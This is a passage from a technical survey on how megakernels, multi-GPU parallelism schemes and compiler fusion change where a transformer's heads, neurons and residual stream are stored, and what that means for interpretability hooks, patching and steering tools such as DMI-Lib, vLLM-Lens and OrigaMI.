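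A single kernel does not by itself cause this overlap. *FlashFormer* (Nrusimha, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) runs Llama-3.1-8B, the running example, in one kernel, but all processors wait for one another several times per layer. The kernel can still load weights early, but it computes only one part of one layer at a time.

### What still passes through main memory

A megakernel could in principle keep many more values on the chip, but the Llama-1B program still passes results between instructions through main memory, including queries, keys, values, the heads' weighted averages, neuron activations and the residual stream. On a B200 GPU, Spector and colleagues found that storing these results, waiting until they were ready and loading them again took 250 of the 600 microseconds per token. Most of the values that the program never writes to main memory, such as attention weights and the output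 of SiLU, are ones that ordinary fusion also keeps out of it.

In the MLP layer, FlashFormer never writes the 14,336 neuron activations to main memory. Each thread block computes its share of the activations, immediately multiplies them by the matching part of the down matrix, and adds the result to its own running total, a vector of 4,096 numbers. At the end of the layer, the kernel adds the totals from all thread blocks to the residual stream. If each of an H100's 132 processors ran one thread block, each block would handle about 109 neurons.

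A researcher would find these activations harder to read in FlashFormer than in ordinary compiled code, which stores them. But each neuron has a more definite location in FlashFormer. The same thread block computes the neuron's activation and its contribution to the output, and the compiler chooses that block in advance.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use coding agents to write megakernels. In *ForgeMegakernel*, they say that fusion leaves the final scores as the only values an outside checker can read, and that the KV cache is the only intermediate result that has to reach main memory. That is the minimum a megakernel must store, but the Llama-1B program stores more. Li and colleagues use the KV cache to find errors. They compare each layer's keys and values with those from a PyTorch version, and the first large difference shows roughly where the megakernel went wrong.

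They also found that, on the model MiniCPM5-1B, SGLang wrote 7.7 MB to main memory per token and their megakernel wrote 1.4 MB. The reduced traffic saved less than a microsecond, and most of the speedup came from removing the gaps between kernels. In the four configurations they profiled, processors still spent 218 to 304 microseconds per token waiting at counters because of data dependencies.

### Speed and scope

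The Llama-1B megakernel used 78% of an H100's memory bandwidth. It took less than a millisecond per token, and ran over 1.5 times as fast as SGLang and almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM. These figures are for one sequence at a time, with a prompt of 32 tokens and a reply of 128. Li and colleagues measured 74.6% bandwidth use when they ran the program on their own H100, which is close enough to support the original result.

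Larger models usually gain less because each operation takes longer, so the gaps between operations matter less. Nrusimha and colleagues report that FlashFormer ran Llama-3.1-8B 8% to 22% faster than GPTFast, a fast PyTorch implementation, and used about 82% of the available bandwidth. FlashFormer, too, handles only one sequence at a time.

The Llama-70B version of September 2025 supports much more of what a real service needs. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, in *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?*, say that it handles batches of any size and can process some users' prompts while it generates replies for others. It processed 65,536 prompts about 22% faster than SGLang. Its nine instruction types include a separate one for normalisation, because repeating that work for a large batch would add too much computation. The group released it as research code that is sensitive to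 compiler versions and GPU setup, and they do not plan to support it.

Cohere built a complete serving system around its megakernel and released the code in September 2026. Requests can join and leave the batch as they arrive and finish. For a single request, the system generated 292 tokens per second on an H100, compared with 185 for vLLM. With batches of up to eight requests, it generated tokens 1.25 to 1.41 times as fast as vLLM on five benchmarks. It still took longer in total on one of them, LiveCodeBench, because its answers contained 45% more tokens. Cohere does not explain why they were longer.

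Cohere's system runs on one GPU, takes at most eight requests at a time and uses the megakernel only to generate replies. Ordinary PyTorch kernels process the prompts, and generation stops while they run. The same layer therefore runs as separate kernels for prompt tokens and as part of the megakernel for reply tokens.

Running the whole model as one kernel is not always fastest. *One Megakernel is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Joseph and Chauhan, 2026) tested three models at various batch sizes on an H100, and the best designs used from zero to four megakernels. For Llama-1B, separate megakernels for the prompt and the reply beat a combined one, which ran short of registers and took about 15% longer on each prompt layer. For the speech model Qwen3-TTS, four megakernels were best up to a batch size of 32, but ordinary kernels were faster at 48 and 64. A change in the number of users could therefore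 be a reason to restore the boundaries between kernels.

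## Layers, heads and neurons split across GPUs

Apart from the Llama-70B megakernel, the programs described so far ran on one GPU, but the largest models do not fit on one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) presents a 405-billion-parameter model, which needs 405 GB even at one byte per parameter. The H100 GPUs that Meta trained it on have 80 GB each. Smaller models can also run faster on several GPUs, because each GPU then has fewer weights to read per token. Engineers can divide a model by heads and neurons, by layers or by tokens, and each choice leaves different components undivided.

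### Dividing heads and neurons

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices within a layer across several GPUs that work on the same tokens. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) introduced the version that is now standard in *Megatron-LM*. They trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, splitting each copy of the model across eight GPUs.

In the notation of Shoeybi and colleagues, each column of an MLP layer's first matrix contains one neuron's reading weights, and each row of the second matrix contains one neuron's writing weights. They split the first matrix by columns and the second by rows, so that a neuron's reading and writing weights are on the same GPU. That GPU can compute the neuron's activation and its contribution to the output without waiting for the others. In Llama, the same split keeps a neuron's three vectors, $g_m$, $u_m$ and $d_m$, on one GPU.

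If the first matrix were split by rows, each GPU would have only part of each neuron's reading vector and could compute only part of that neuron's gate value. Suppose two GPUs get 2 and −2 for their parts. The gate value is 0, and SiLU of 0 is 0. If each GPU applied SiLU to its own part, they would get 1.76 and −0.24, which add up to 1.52. The GPUs would therefore have to add their parts before applying SiLU, and the column split avoids this round of communication.

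Shoeybi and colleagues split the attention query, key and value matrices by head, so that each head's share is on one GPU. Each GPU computes the attention weights and weighted averages for its own heads, then multiplies the averages by those heads' part of the output matrix. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B divides as follows.

| | 1 GPU | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query heads per GPU | 32 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
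| Key-value heads per GPU | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies of each key-value head | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neurons per GPU | 14,336 | 3,584 | 1,792 | 896 |

Llama's query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, called key-value heads, so 16 GPUs cannot each hold a different one. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had the same problem with the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which also has 8 key-value heads, and stored each one on several GPUs (*Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference*).

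In the running example, two GPUs would then hold copies of the same keys and values, and each would run two of the four query heads in the group. A researcher who overwrites a key on only one of these GPUs changes the attention patterns of only two of the four heads. To reproduce a patch from the reference implementation, where all four heads share one array, the researcher has to change both copies.

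### The all-reduce

The output of an MLP layer is a sum over all its neurons, so a GPU that holds only some of them can compute only part of the sum. In a layer with four neurons, for example, the activations might be 2, 3, 1 and 4, and the neurons' output weights for one dimension of the residual stream might be 1, −1, 2 and 0.5. GPU A has the first two neurons and computes 2 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −1. GPU B has the other two and computes 1 × 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4. The layer's output for this dimension is 3, which neither GPU has until the two partial sums are added.

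The two GPUs then perform an all-reduce, a communication step that adds the partial results and gives each GPU the total, which is 3 here. If each neuron had been on its own GPU, the four partial results would have been 2, −3, 2 and 2, and all four GPUs would also have ended up with 3.

In Llama-3.1-8B on four GPUs, each partial result is a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same size as the complete output, but it sums the contributions of only 3,584 neurons. A hook attached just before the all-reduce therefore returns an array with the right shape but the wrong contents, and the program raises no error. A simple test is to compare the arrays on two GPUs, which match only after the all-reduce.

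The attention heads need an all-reduce as well. Each GPU first adds up the contributions of its own eight heads, and the all-reduce adds the four sums. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with two all-reduces each, so one pass performs 64. If a previous-token head is on one GPU and the induction head that depends on it, in the next layer, is on another, the previous-token head's contribution reaches the second GPU through an all-reduce, already summed with those of the other 31 heads in its layer.

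Whether an intervention comes before or after the all-reduce determines how many GPUs it has to change. Suppose a researcher wants to raise the layer's output in the example by 2, to 5. After the all-reduce, the researcher has to add 2 on both GPUs. Before it, adding 2 on GPU A is enough, because 1 + 4 = 5, and adding 2 on both GPUs would give 1 + 6 = 7. Removing a neuron requires a change only on the GPU that has it. If GPU A sets the second neuron's activation to zero, its partial result becomes 2, and both GPUs receive 2 + 4 = 6.

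Shoeybi and colleagues also divided the vocabulary among the GPUs. At the start of the model, each GPU looks up the tokens in its part of the vocabulary and contributes zeros for the rest, and an all-reduce combines the results. At the end, each of four GPUs running Llama would compute scores for about 32,000 of the 128,000 possible next tokens. AWS's *Tensor Parallelism (TP)*, part of the documentation for Amazon's AI chips, describes a program that can find the highest score without gathering all the scores. The model can then pick a token without any chip holding the full list of scores that many patching experiments measure.

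### Copies of the residual stream

After an all-reduce, each GPU adds the total to its own copy of the residual stream and normalises the result. Shoeybi and colleagues chose to repeat this work on every GPU to avoid the communication needed if one GPU did it and sent the result to the others. The running example on four GPUs thus has four identical copies of each token's vector.

A tool for vLLM from April 2026, described in vLLM-Lens' *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, reads the residual stream during a run. It reads from only one GPU in each tensor-parallel group, because the copies of the stream are identical after the all-reduce. The tool can also steer the model, or change its behaviour by adding a vector to the stream, which it has to do on every GPU in the group.

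Suppose one dimension of the stream is 10 on both GPUs, and a researcher adds 2 on GPU A alone. In the next layer, GPU A's heads and neurons read 12 in that dimension, while GPU B's read 10. If the next all-reduce gives both GPUs a total of 3, the copies become 15 and 13, and they stay 2 apart for the rest of the run. Changing the residual stream in the reference implementation can't reproduce this. The researcher would have to change the input to half of the heads and neurons in every later layer, and then the input used to compute half of the vocabulary's scores.

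*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) presents a similar tool for models split over four GPUs. It records the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer, then uses the logit lens after the run to convert them into predictions of the next token. The tensor parallelism scheme of Shoeybi and colleagues splits queries and neuron activations across GPUs but keeps the whole residual stream on every GPU, so the paper's statement that tensor parallelism shards a model's hidden states across devices does not hold for the residual stream under that scheme.

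On Llama-3.1-8B, their tool generated 20 to 25 tokens per second while recording. Their version of an older tool, which reran the model for each layer, generated 0.6 tokens per second. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, recording a 1,500-token reply takes 1.97 GB for each kind of value. The caption of their table of speeds for larger models still contains a note to replace dummy values, so those figures are better ignored.

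### Different tokens on different GPUs

Identical copies waste memory, particularly in training, when the program must keep many values for the backward pass. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) pointed out that normalisation and the residual addition process each token separately, so the GPUs can divide the tokens among themselves for these steps. They called this sequence parallelism and combined it with tensor parallelism.

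Suppose the example has a second token. The partial results for token 1 are again −1 and 4, and those for token 2 are 5 and 2. An all-reduce would give both GPUs both totals, 3 and 7. Sequence parallelism instead uses a reduce-scatter, which also adds the partial results but gives GPU A only the 3 and GPU B only the 7. Each GPU adds its total to its own token's residual stream and normalises the result. The next layer's heads need all the tokens, so an all-gather then gives both GPUs both normalised vectors.

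Sequence parallelism adds no communication, because a common way to perform an all-reduce is a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, and sequence parallelism only moves the residual addition and the normalisation between those two steps. By the formulas of Korthikanti and colleagues, a layer of their GPT-style models split over eight GPUs takes 13 bytes of memory on each GPU for every number in the residual stream, or 4.25 bytes with sequence parallelism, excluding the attention scores.

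The residual stream is now split across the GPUs by token. In Llama-3.1-8B at 8,192 tokens, each of four GPUs stores the stream for 2,048 tokens, which takes 17 MB rather than 67 MB. Every GPU still briefly holds the normalised vectors for all the tokens, so $x_i$ is on one GPU while $\hat{x}_i$ is on all four. A tool that read the stream on one GPU would miss three quarters of the tokens, but steering a token would require a change on only one GPU.

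How the stream is stored across cores can change in the middle of a conversation. AWS documents a program that runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on eight of Amazon's processor cores. The cores split the tokens between them while processing the prompt. When the model writes the reply, every core has a full copy of the stream, because there are usually too few new tokens at a time to be worth dividing.

### Whole layers on different GPUs

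Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to each GPU, so every head, neuron and MLP layer is complete on one GPU. With Llama-3.1-8B on four GPUs, the first GPU could have layers 0 to 7, the second layers 8 to 15, and so on. One GPU passes the residual stream to the next, so each token's stream is on one GPU at a time.

Processing a batch of text whole would leave three of the four GPUs idle at any moment, so the program splits the batch into smaller ones and starts each as soon as the first GPU is free.

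| Step | Layers 0–7 | Layers 8–15 | Layers 16–23 | Layers 24–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Batch A | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | Batch B | Batch A | idle | idle |
| 3 | Batch C | Batch B | Batch A | idle |
| 4 | Batch D | Batch C | Batch B | Batch A |

By step 4, each group of layers is processing a different batch. Each batch still goes through the layers in order, but at any moment the GPUs are working on different layers. A researcher can leave a hook for layer 20 on the third GPU, provided the hook tracks which batch is passing through.

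A GPU's layers need not be consecutive. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* includes an illustration of a pipeline with eight groups of layers on four GPUs, in which the first GPU runs the first and fifth groups. If the running example used this arrangement, the first GPU would have layers 0 to 3 and 16 to 19, and each batch would visit it twice. The purpose is to shorten the idle periods at the start and end. With $P$ GPUs, $V$ groups of layers per GPU and $M$ batches, the ratio of idle time to working time is

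$$\frac{P-1}{V M}$$

With four GPUs and ten batches, this is 30% for one group per GPU and 15% for two.

Tensor parallelism requires GPUs to communicate twice in every layer, while pipeline parallelism requires it only where one group of layers ends and the next begins. Connections within a machine are usually much faster than those between machines, so engineers often use tensor parallelism within a machine and pipeline parallelism across machines, as in vLLM.

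vLLM-Lens supports this combination, and its developers tried it on models of up to a trillion parameters. They ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples of role-playing, using machines with four H100 GPUs each. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for some property of the text in the residual stream.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Groups of layers | GPUs per layer | Minutes for the evaluation |
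|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 1 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 | 1 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 4 | 4 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 (8-bit) | 745 | 5 | 4 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 4:26 |

In the Kimi run, each of the four GPUs on one machine had a copy of the residual stream between two layers of the same group, and the other twelve GPUs did not have it. vLLM also mixes tokens from different requests in one batch, so the tool looks up which rows belong to which request before it reads or steers anything. In a test on one GPU with a 30-billion-parameter model, reading one layer's stream made generation about 20% slower than in ordinary vLLM.

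The runs are good evidence that a very large model's residual stream can still be accessed when the model is split across GPUs. They don't show whether heads or neurons can be, because the tool so far works only with the residual stream. A neuron's activation is on only one GPU in its group, so the rule of reading any one GPU's copy would not work for it.

### One text on several GPUs

Context parallelism splits a long text among GPUs that each have the same weights. The GPUs have to communicate to compute attention, since a token on one GPU may attend to tokens on another, but not to compute the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

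Later tokens have more earlier tokens to attend to, so giving each GPU one continuous stretch of text would leave the last GPU with the most work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and Yang and colleagues both balance the work by pairing early chunks of text with late ones. For four GPUs, they cut the text into eight equal chunks and give the first GPU the first and last chunks, the second GPU the second and seventh, and so on. In a text of 8,192 tokens, token 7,500 would be on the first GPU and token 3,000 on the third. If an induction head attends from token 7,500 to token 3,000, its query and key start out on different GPUs.

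When Meta trained Llama 3, each GPU first collected the keys and values of the whole text and then computed attention for its own tokens. In *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023), devices instead pass keys and values around a ring, and each device works on the block it currently holds. This allowed training on sequences of over 30 million tokens. In both cases, the GPU that holds a token does all the calculations for that token's attention weights in one head.

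Yang and colleagues added a version in which the queries travel around the ring while the keys and values stay in place. Each GPU computes a partial output for each query from the keys and values it holds, then sends it back to the query's original GPU. That GPU merges the partial outputs with the log-sum formula that FlashAttention kernels use for split keys. According to *Mesh-Attention* (2025), the merge is also exact across GPUs, so the head's output is the same even though no GPU has computed the whole softmax.

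The program can choose between the two rings at run time, depending on how much of the conversation is already in the KV cache. Passing queries is faster when few tokens are new and many are cached. In a test with 128,000 tokens on four machines, the two versions were equally fast when 5% of the tokens were new. So the program can spread one token's softmax over several machines for a short follow-up question, even though it did not do so for the user's long first message.

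When the model writes a reply, Yang and colleagues assign the new tokens to the machines in turn, so that no machine's KV cache fills up before the others'. The keys of neighbouring tokens in the reply are therefore on different machines.

### Splits chosen by a compiler

In the schemes above, an engineer decides how to divide each matrix. *GSPMD* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents an extension of XLA that automates most of these decisions. The user writes the model as if for a single device and adds annotations that specify how to divide a few arrays. For a transformer, seven annotations per layer were enough, covering about 0.7% of all the arrays in the graph.

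GSPMD works out the rest by passing over the graph repeatedly, forward and backward. If a note marks the neurons' inputs as divided by neuron, the compiler divides the output of the nonlinear function the same way, because the devices then have nothing to exchange. It handles such element-by-element operations before matrix multiplications, which can sensibly be divided in more than one way. Once the passes make no more changes, the compiler writes one program for all devices and inserts the all-reduces and other communication steps.

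The compiler treats the dimensions of an array alike, so it can split an attention head across devices. Xu and colleagues divided the heads among the devices and kept each head's queries and keys whole. But GSPMD produces a valid program for any set of notes, so a user could ask it to divide the 128 numbers within each head instead. With four devices, each would have 32 numbers of every query and key and could compute only part of each score. The devices would have to add these parts before the softmax, and none of them would have a complete head. The program would compute the same function, but slowly.

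Xu and colleagues divided the residual stream in this way. One of their models had a stream 8,192 numbers wide and ran on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, arranged in an 8 by 16 grid. Between layers, each core stored 512 of the 8,192 numbers for 8 of the 64 texts in the batch. The cores gathered complete vectors at the start of each attention or MLP layer and divided them again at the end.

So between layers, a token's residual stream was spread over 16 cores. A probe that takes the stream's dot product with a direction would need a sum over all 16, while changing a single dimension would affect just one core. Korthikanti and colleagues object to this division because normalisation needs an average over the whole vector, which the cores can compute only by communicating. Their own method keeps each token's vector whole.

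Updating JAX may move part of a model to another device even if nobody has edited the model's code. A JAX migration guide announced that a newer system, Shardy, would become JAX's only partitioner after March 2026. The guide warns that Shardy can divide arrays slightly differently from GSPMD because it considers operations in a different order and resolves conflicts by different rules. OpenXLA, the project behind XLA, planned for Shardy to make the partitioning decisions but initially use GSPMD's method of turning them into a program.

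### The same weights in another arrangement

The table shows what each scheme does to the components when used alone. The last row is Xu and colleagues' arrangement on 128 cores.

| Scheme | One head or neuron | One MLP layer | One token's residual stream between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Whole, on one GPU | Split over all GPUs | Whole, with a copy on every GPU |
| Tensor and sequence parallelism | Whole, on one GPU | Split over all GPUs | Whole, on one GPU |
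| Pipeline parallelism | Whole, on one GPU | Whole, on one GPU | Whole, on one GPU at a time |
| Context parallelism | Whole, with a copy on every GPU | Whole, with a copy on every GPU | Whole, on the GPU that has the token |
| GSPMD example | Whole during use, on 8 cores with different texts | Split 16 ways | Split over 16 cores |

Heads and neurons stay largely intact in all of these schemes, though the table doesn't show the duplicated keys and values or the softmax that several GPUs can share. Splitting a head or neuron would force the GPUs to communicate before applying softmax or SiLU, because those functions are nonlinear. An MLP layer's output is a sum over neurons, so engineers can split it between any two neurons.

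None of these arrangements is part of the trained model. The file of weights has one matrix for each operation, and each GPU loads its share when the program starts. In vLLM, one launch option sets the number of GPUs for tensor parallelism. If Llama-3.1-8B is run on eight GPUs instead of four, the fifth query head of every layer moves from the first GPU to the second. Its layer and head number stay the same, and so do the model's outputs, apart from rounding.

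Meta changed the arrangement while training the 405-billion-parameter model, but always split each layer over 8 GPUs and the layers into 16 groups. On 8,192 GPUs, it ran 64 copies of the model on different texts, which is called data parallelism. On 16,384 GPUs, it ran 128 copies. For texts of 131,072 tokens, also on 16,384 GPUs, it ran 8 copies and divided each text among 16 sets of GPUs. Each head therefore ran on 64 GPUs in the first setup and 128 in the other two.

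Yang and colleagues ran the finished model in five arrangements, each time with a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

| Arrangement | GPUs | Query heads per GPU | GPUs that run one head | Seconds to first token | Milliseconds per later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism over 8 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 42.0 | 46 |
| Tensor parallelism over 16 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 29.9 | 40 |
| Tensor parallelism over 32 | 32 | 4 | 1 | 19.8 | 47 |
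| Tensor over 8, context over 2 | 16 | 16 | 2 | 21.0 | 60 |
| Tensor over 8, context over 4 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 11.0 | 71 |

On 32 GPUs, adding context parallelism almost halved the wait for the first token compared with tensor parallelism alone, but each later token took 50% longer. Yang and colleagues therefore think context parallelism works best in a service that divides the model differently for prompts and replies. In such a service, a head could run on four GPUs while the model processes the prompt and on a fifth while it generates the reply.

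## What happens when a compiled model is asked for an internal value

Programmers had to look for values that a compiler had moved or deleted long before anyone did this with transformers. A debugger lets a programmer stop a running program and look up a variable by its name in the source code. This is easy if the machine follows the source line by line, but harder if an optimising compiler has reordered or deleted operations.

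### Variables without a current value

*Symbolic Debugging of Optimized Code* (Hennessy, 1982) calls a variable noncurrent if its stored value differs from the one that the source code implies at the point where the program has stopped. Suppose `total` starts at 0, one line sets it to 12, and a later line overwrites it before anything reads it. The compiler can delete the assignment of 12. If the programmer stops the program between the two lines, `total` should be 12, but the memory still holds 0.

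Hennessy gave algorithms for finding such variables and, where possible, restoring their values. In the example, the price and the tax are still in memory, so a debugger could add them and show 12. If the program had already overwritten the price, the debugger could only report that the value was gone.

Modern compilers can write debug information for an optimised program. In DWARF, a format common on Linux, the entry for a variable can list where the value is during each of several ranges of machine instructions. It might be in a register for the first 40 instructions and in main memory for the next 60. An entry can also give a formula for computing the value. Where the entry gives neither a location nor a formula, the debugger reports the variable as optimised out.

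### Tracing a kernel back to source operations

The closest thing to this for a transformer's components, though not an exact equivalent, is provenance tracking in PyTorch, which links the kernels TorchInductor generates to the operations they came from. Each node in the graph records the line of Python code that produced it. When TorchInductor merges several nodes into a kernel, it lists them in a comment in the generated code and includes the operations' names in the kernel's name. With a debugging option, PyTorch also saves the links between the kernels and the graph before and after optimisation. One kernel can come from many operations, and one operation can end up in several kernels.

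In the gated MLP example, a researcher could use this record to find the kernel that adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, even though that kernel also normalises the sum for the next layer. But the record covers operations rather than values, so it does not show which register holds the inverse square root, or when. If the program uses one compiled version for all 32 layers, the record locates an operation within a layer but does not give the layer number, which the researcher has to work out from the order of the calls.

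To see a value inside a kernel, the researcher usually has to change the program.

### The hook as a barrier

An ordinary PyTorch hook is a Python function that runs when a module, such as an MLP layer, starts or finishes. It can read only the module's inputs and outputs, and the CPU has to run it in the middle of the GPU's work. To avoid making the GPU wait for the CPU to launch each kernel, serving programs record the kernel launches of a whole pass through the model as a CUDA graph, which the GPU can replay. Hooks can't run during a replay because they are Python functions.

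Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, present DMI-Lib, a tool that avoids this problem. The researcher can insert a hook at any point in the model's PyTorch code. The hook returns its input array unchanged and launches a small kernel that copies the array into a reserved buffer in main GPU memory. A separate CPU thread later collects the copies. Because the copying is a GPU operation, it can be part of the CUDA graph. According to the code's documentation, ProjectDMX's *DMI*, the hooks also work with torch.compile, although vLLM users have to turn off the cache of compiled programs.

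The hook still changes the program around it. The copying kernel can read only from main memory, so the compiled program must write any value it would have kept in a register to main memory, in the model's storage format. The compiler also can't optimise across the hook. For example, a hook between SiLU and the multiplication in Llama's MLP layer splits the fused kernel in two. The split brings back the two passes over the array that fusion had saved, and the copy adds another two.

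Reading a value doesn't have to split the kernel, because the compiler could have the kernel write that value as an extra output. Changing the value with a separate operation requires a split, because the rest of the calculation can't run until the new value is ready.

### Hooks that change the model's output

Yu and colleagues tested the side effects on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, running in vLLM. They checked whether adding each type of hook changed even one bit of the model's output.

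In bfloat16, hooks on the queries and keys changed the model's output, but hooks on the values, the heads' weighted averages, the attention output, the neuron activations and the MLP's output did not. In 32-bit format, every hook that could read its value left the model's output identical, including those on the residual stream. No hook could read the attention scores or weights, because the fused attention kernel never stores them.

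Yu and colleagues attribute the changes to disrupted fusion, which can make the program round a 32-bit intermediate result to 16 bits and then convert it back. This could happen in Qwen3 because its queries and keys go through an extra normalisation step. PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion* lists the unfused kernels, which normalise the queries and keys separately and then apply RoPE. Merging these steps keeps the normalised numbers on the chip. vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* describes a kernel that merges them but is off by default, and TorchInductor can also merge simple steps like these by itself.

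For example, suppose the normalised query has a pair of numbers, 1.23 and 1.22, and RoPE rotates it by 45 degrees. The first number of the rotated pair is $(1.23 - 1.22)/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.0071. Numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart in bfloat16, so storing the pair in that format before the rotation rounds it to 1.2266 and 1.2188. The first rotated number is then about 0.0055. With 32-bit storage, the hook adds no such rounding.

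A hook at this point may bring the compiled model closer to the reference implementation, which usually rounds after each operation. So the output without the hook is not necessarily the one that interpretability researchers study.

Some hooks changed nothing in bfloat16, which suggests that vLLM was already rounding most of the hooked values to 16 bits, presumably because it was already storing them. If the program had been keeping a value in 32-bit precision, forcing it into 16 bits would probably have changed some bit of the output.

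Yu and colleagues ran the same model with ordinary attention to look at its attention weights, because the fused kernel does not output them as an array. The prompt named John and Mary and stopped just before the name of the person John gave a notebook to, and the model correctly continued with "Mary". One head in layer 2 attended from a repeated name to its first occurrence, and one in layer 19 attended from every position almost entirely to the first word. Researchers had already found both patterns in other models.

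### The price of continuous reading

With seven hooks in every layer (224 in total for Llama-3.1-8B), DMI-Lib slowed batch processing by 0.4% to 6.8% across three models. Ordinary PyTorch hooks slowed batch processing by 34% to 60%, and NNsight, a research library for reading and changing values inside a model, slowed it by 54% to 71%. When the model served requests as they arrived, DMI-Lib's overhead was about 6% on average.

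Most of the saving comes from keeping the hooks inside the GPU program. Yu and colleagues also tested a version of DMI-Lib that used Python functions instead of the copying kernel. Its overhead for generating a token was 64%, compared with 5% for the full version. Almost all of the extra time went on the model's own computation rather than on copying data, because the Python functions interrupted the GPU and prevented it from replaying its CUDA graph.

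The connection to the CPU can carry only a limited amount of data. With 325 hooks, including some on the attention weights from ordinary attention, the GPU produced data faster than the CPU could collect it, and processing prompts took roughly seven to eight times as long as without hooks. DMI-Lib can discard the data for some requests instead of making the model wait. In one test, this reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%.

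vLLM now has its own way to save the residual stream, but only for prompt tokens. In ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, DMI-Lib's developers compared the two on Qwen3-4B. vLLM saved 37 arrays per request, while DMI-Lib captured about 438 per pass and could also do so while the model wrote its reply.

DMI-Lib can read values that tensor parallelism splits across GPUs, which vLLM-Lens does not do. Each GPU saves its own part with a label, and the researcher combines the parts afterwards. The researcher concatenates neuron activations, because each GPU has different neurons, but has to add partial sums from before an all-reduce. DMI-Lib cannot currently patch or steer a model, though its developers plan to add steering.

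### Most interpretability methods use values already in memory

The survey by Blum and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often researchers need values that a serving program doesn't store. They sorted 20 published methods into ten groups by what each reads or changes. Going by these groups, 12 methods use the output of an MLP layer, one uses MLP or attention outputs, and one changes values inside the attention layer. Two change the scores that a mixture-of-experts model uses to choose its experts, and four read attention weights.

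Only the attention weights are missing from main memory in vLLM, so 16 of the 20 methods can use an array that the fused program has. The survey covers methods that could be run while a model is serving users, such as steering and lie or hallucination detection. Researchers who study circuits are more likely to want something like a single head's output.

The finding also depends on the hardware and the settings. Blum and colleagues used A100 GPUs. On the newer Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, vLLM by default merges the all-reduce with the residual addition and the next normalisation when several GPUs share a layer and the batch has few tokens. The complete MLP output, which 12 of the methods use, is then not stored as a separate array. A hook there would presumably prevent the merger, which by vLLM's estimate makes the whole model 5% to 20% faster.

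Some models that store numbers in eight bits are another exception. vLLM merges the calculation of their neuron activations with the conversion to eight bits, so the activations never reach main memory in full precision and a researcher can read only the rounded values. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that some of their hooks break fusions, and that their program does not restore the fused kernel when the hook is inactive.

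### Steering one layer

Blum and colleagues also measured how much leaving the compiled program slows generation. They steered a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different tools and compared the average time per output token with that of vLLM without steering.

| Tool | Extra time per token |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 443% |
| NNsight | 154% |
| OrigaMI | 1.2% |

Steering adds one vector to the residual stream for each token, far too little arithmetic to explain the first two figures. NNsight and TransformerLens run the researcher's code on the CPU, so they cannot use a CUDA graph for the whole pass, and the CPU has to launch every kernel separately. OrigaMI compiles the steering step into a GPU kernel and records it in the CUDA graph with the rest of the model.

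The figure for TransformerLens is the weakest evidence about hooks, because TransformerLens has its own implementation of the model, which lacks many of vLLM's other optimisations, and Blum and colleagues ran it only once. EasySteer, a steering tool that can work in two ways within vLLM, is a better test of the explanation. With simple steering inside the CUDA graph, it was about as fast as OrigaMI. For more complicated changes, it splits the graph and runs the steering step from Python between the pieces, which increased the time per token by up to 68%. The difference between the two modes is mostly due to interrupting the graph.

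OrigaMI can also switch off a hook without recompiling the model. Each hook is a separate entry in the CUDA graph, which OrigaMI can disable in microseconds. In a test on one running service, throughput with all six hooks on was 9.7% lower than ordinary vLLM's, and it matched ordinary vLLM's once all six were off. Restarting vLLM without a hook would have taken the service offline for 28 seconds.

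### Reading, recomputing and creating a value

A request for an internal value can therefore have three results. The compiled version of Llama-3.1-8B already stores the neuron activations in an array in main memory, so a researcher can copy the numbers the model used without changing any other step. Overwriting the array before the down multiplication changes the rest of the run, so patching works as it does in the reference implementation.

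Attention weights are not stored, but a researcher can recompute them from the queries, keys and log-sum, just as a debugger can recompute `total` from the price and the tax. Changing a recomputed weight has no effect on the model, because nothing in the program reads it. To patch the weight, the researcher has to make the corresponding change to a value the program does read, such as the head's output.

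The output of SiLU in a fused MLP kernel is also easy to recompute from the gate values. But a researcher who wants to change it during the run has to make the program store it, or rewrite the kernel. A hook between SiLU and the multiplication makes the program store the array and use it in later steps, so patching works. However, the hook also changes the program, so applying the result to the original program requires assuming that the two compute the same function. Tests by Yu and colleagues show that, for queries and keys in bfloat16, this assumption can fail in the last digits.

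What a researcher can do with the same component can differ between programs. FlashFormer never writes neuron activations to main memory. A researcher could recompute them if the program had stored the MLP's input, but would have to change the kernel to patch them.

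## When the transformed program computes different numbers

GPUs round their results, so fused, absorbed and divided programs usually give slightly different numbers from the reference implementation, and sometimes different text. Compilers and serving programs also have bugs, which can make the numbers plainly wrong.

### Why the order of addition matters

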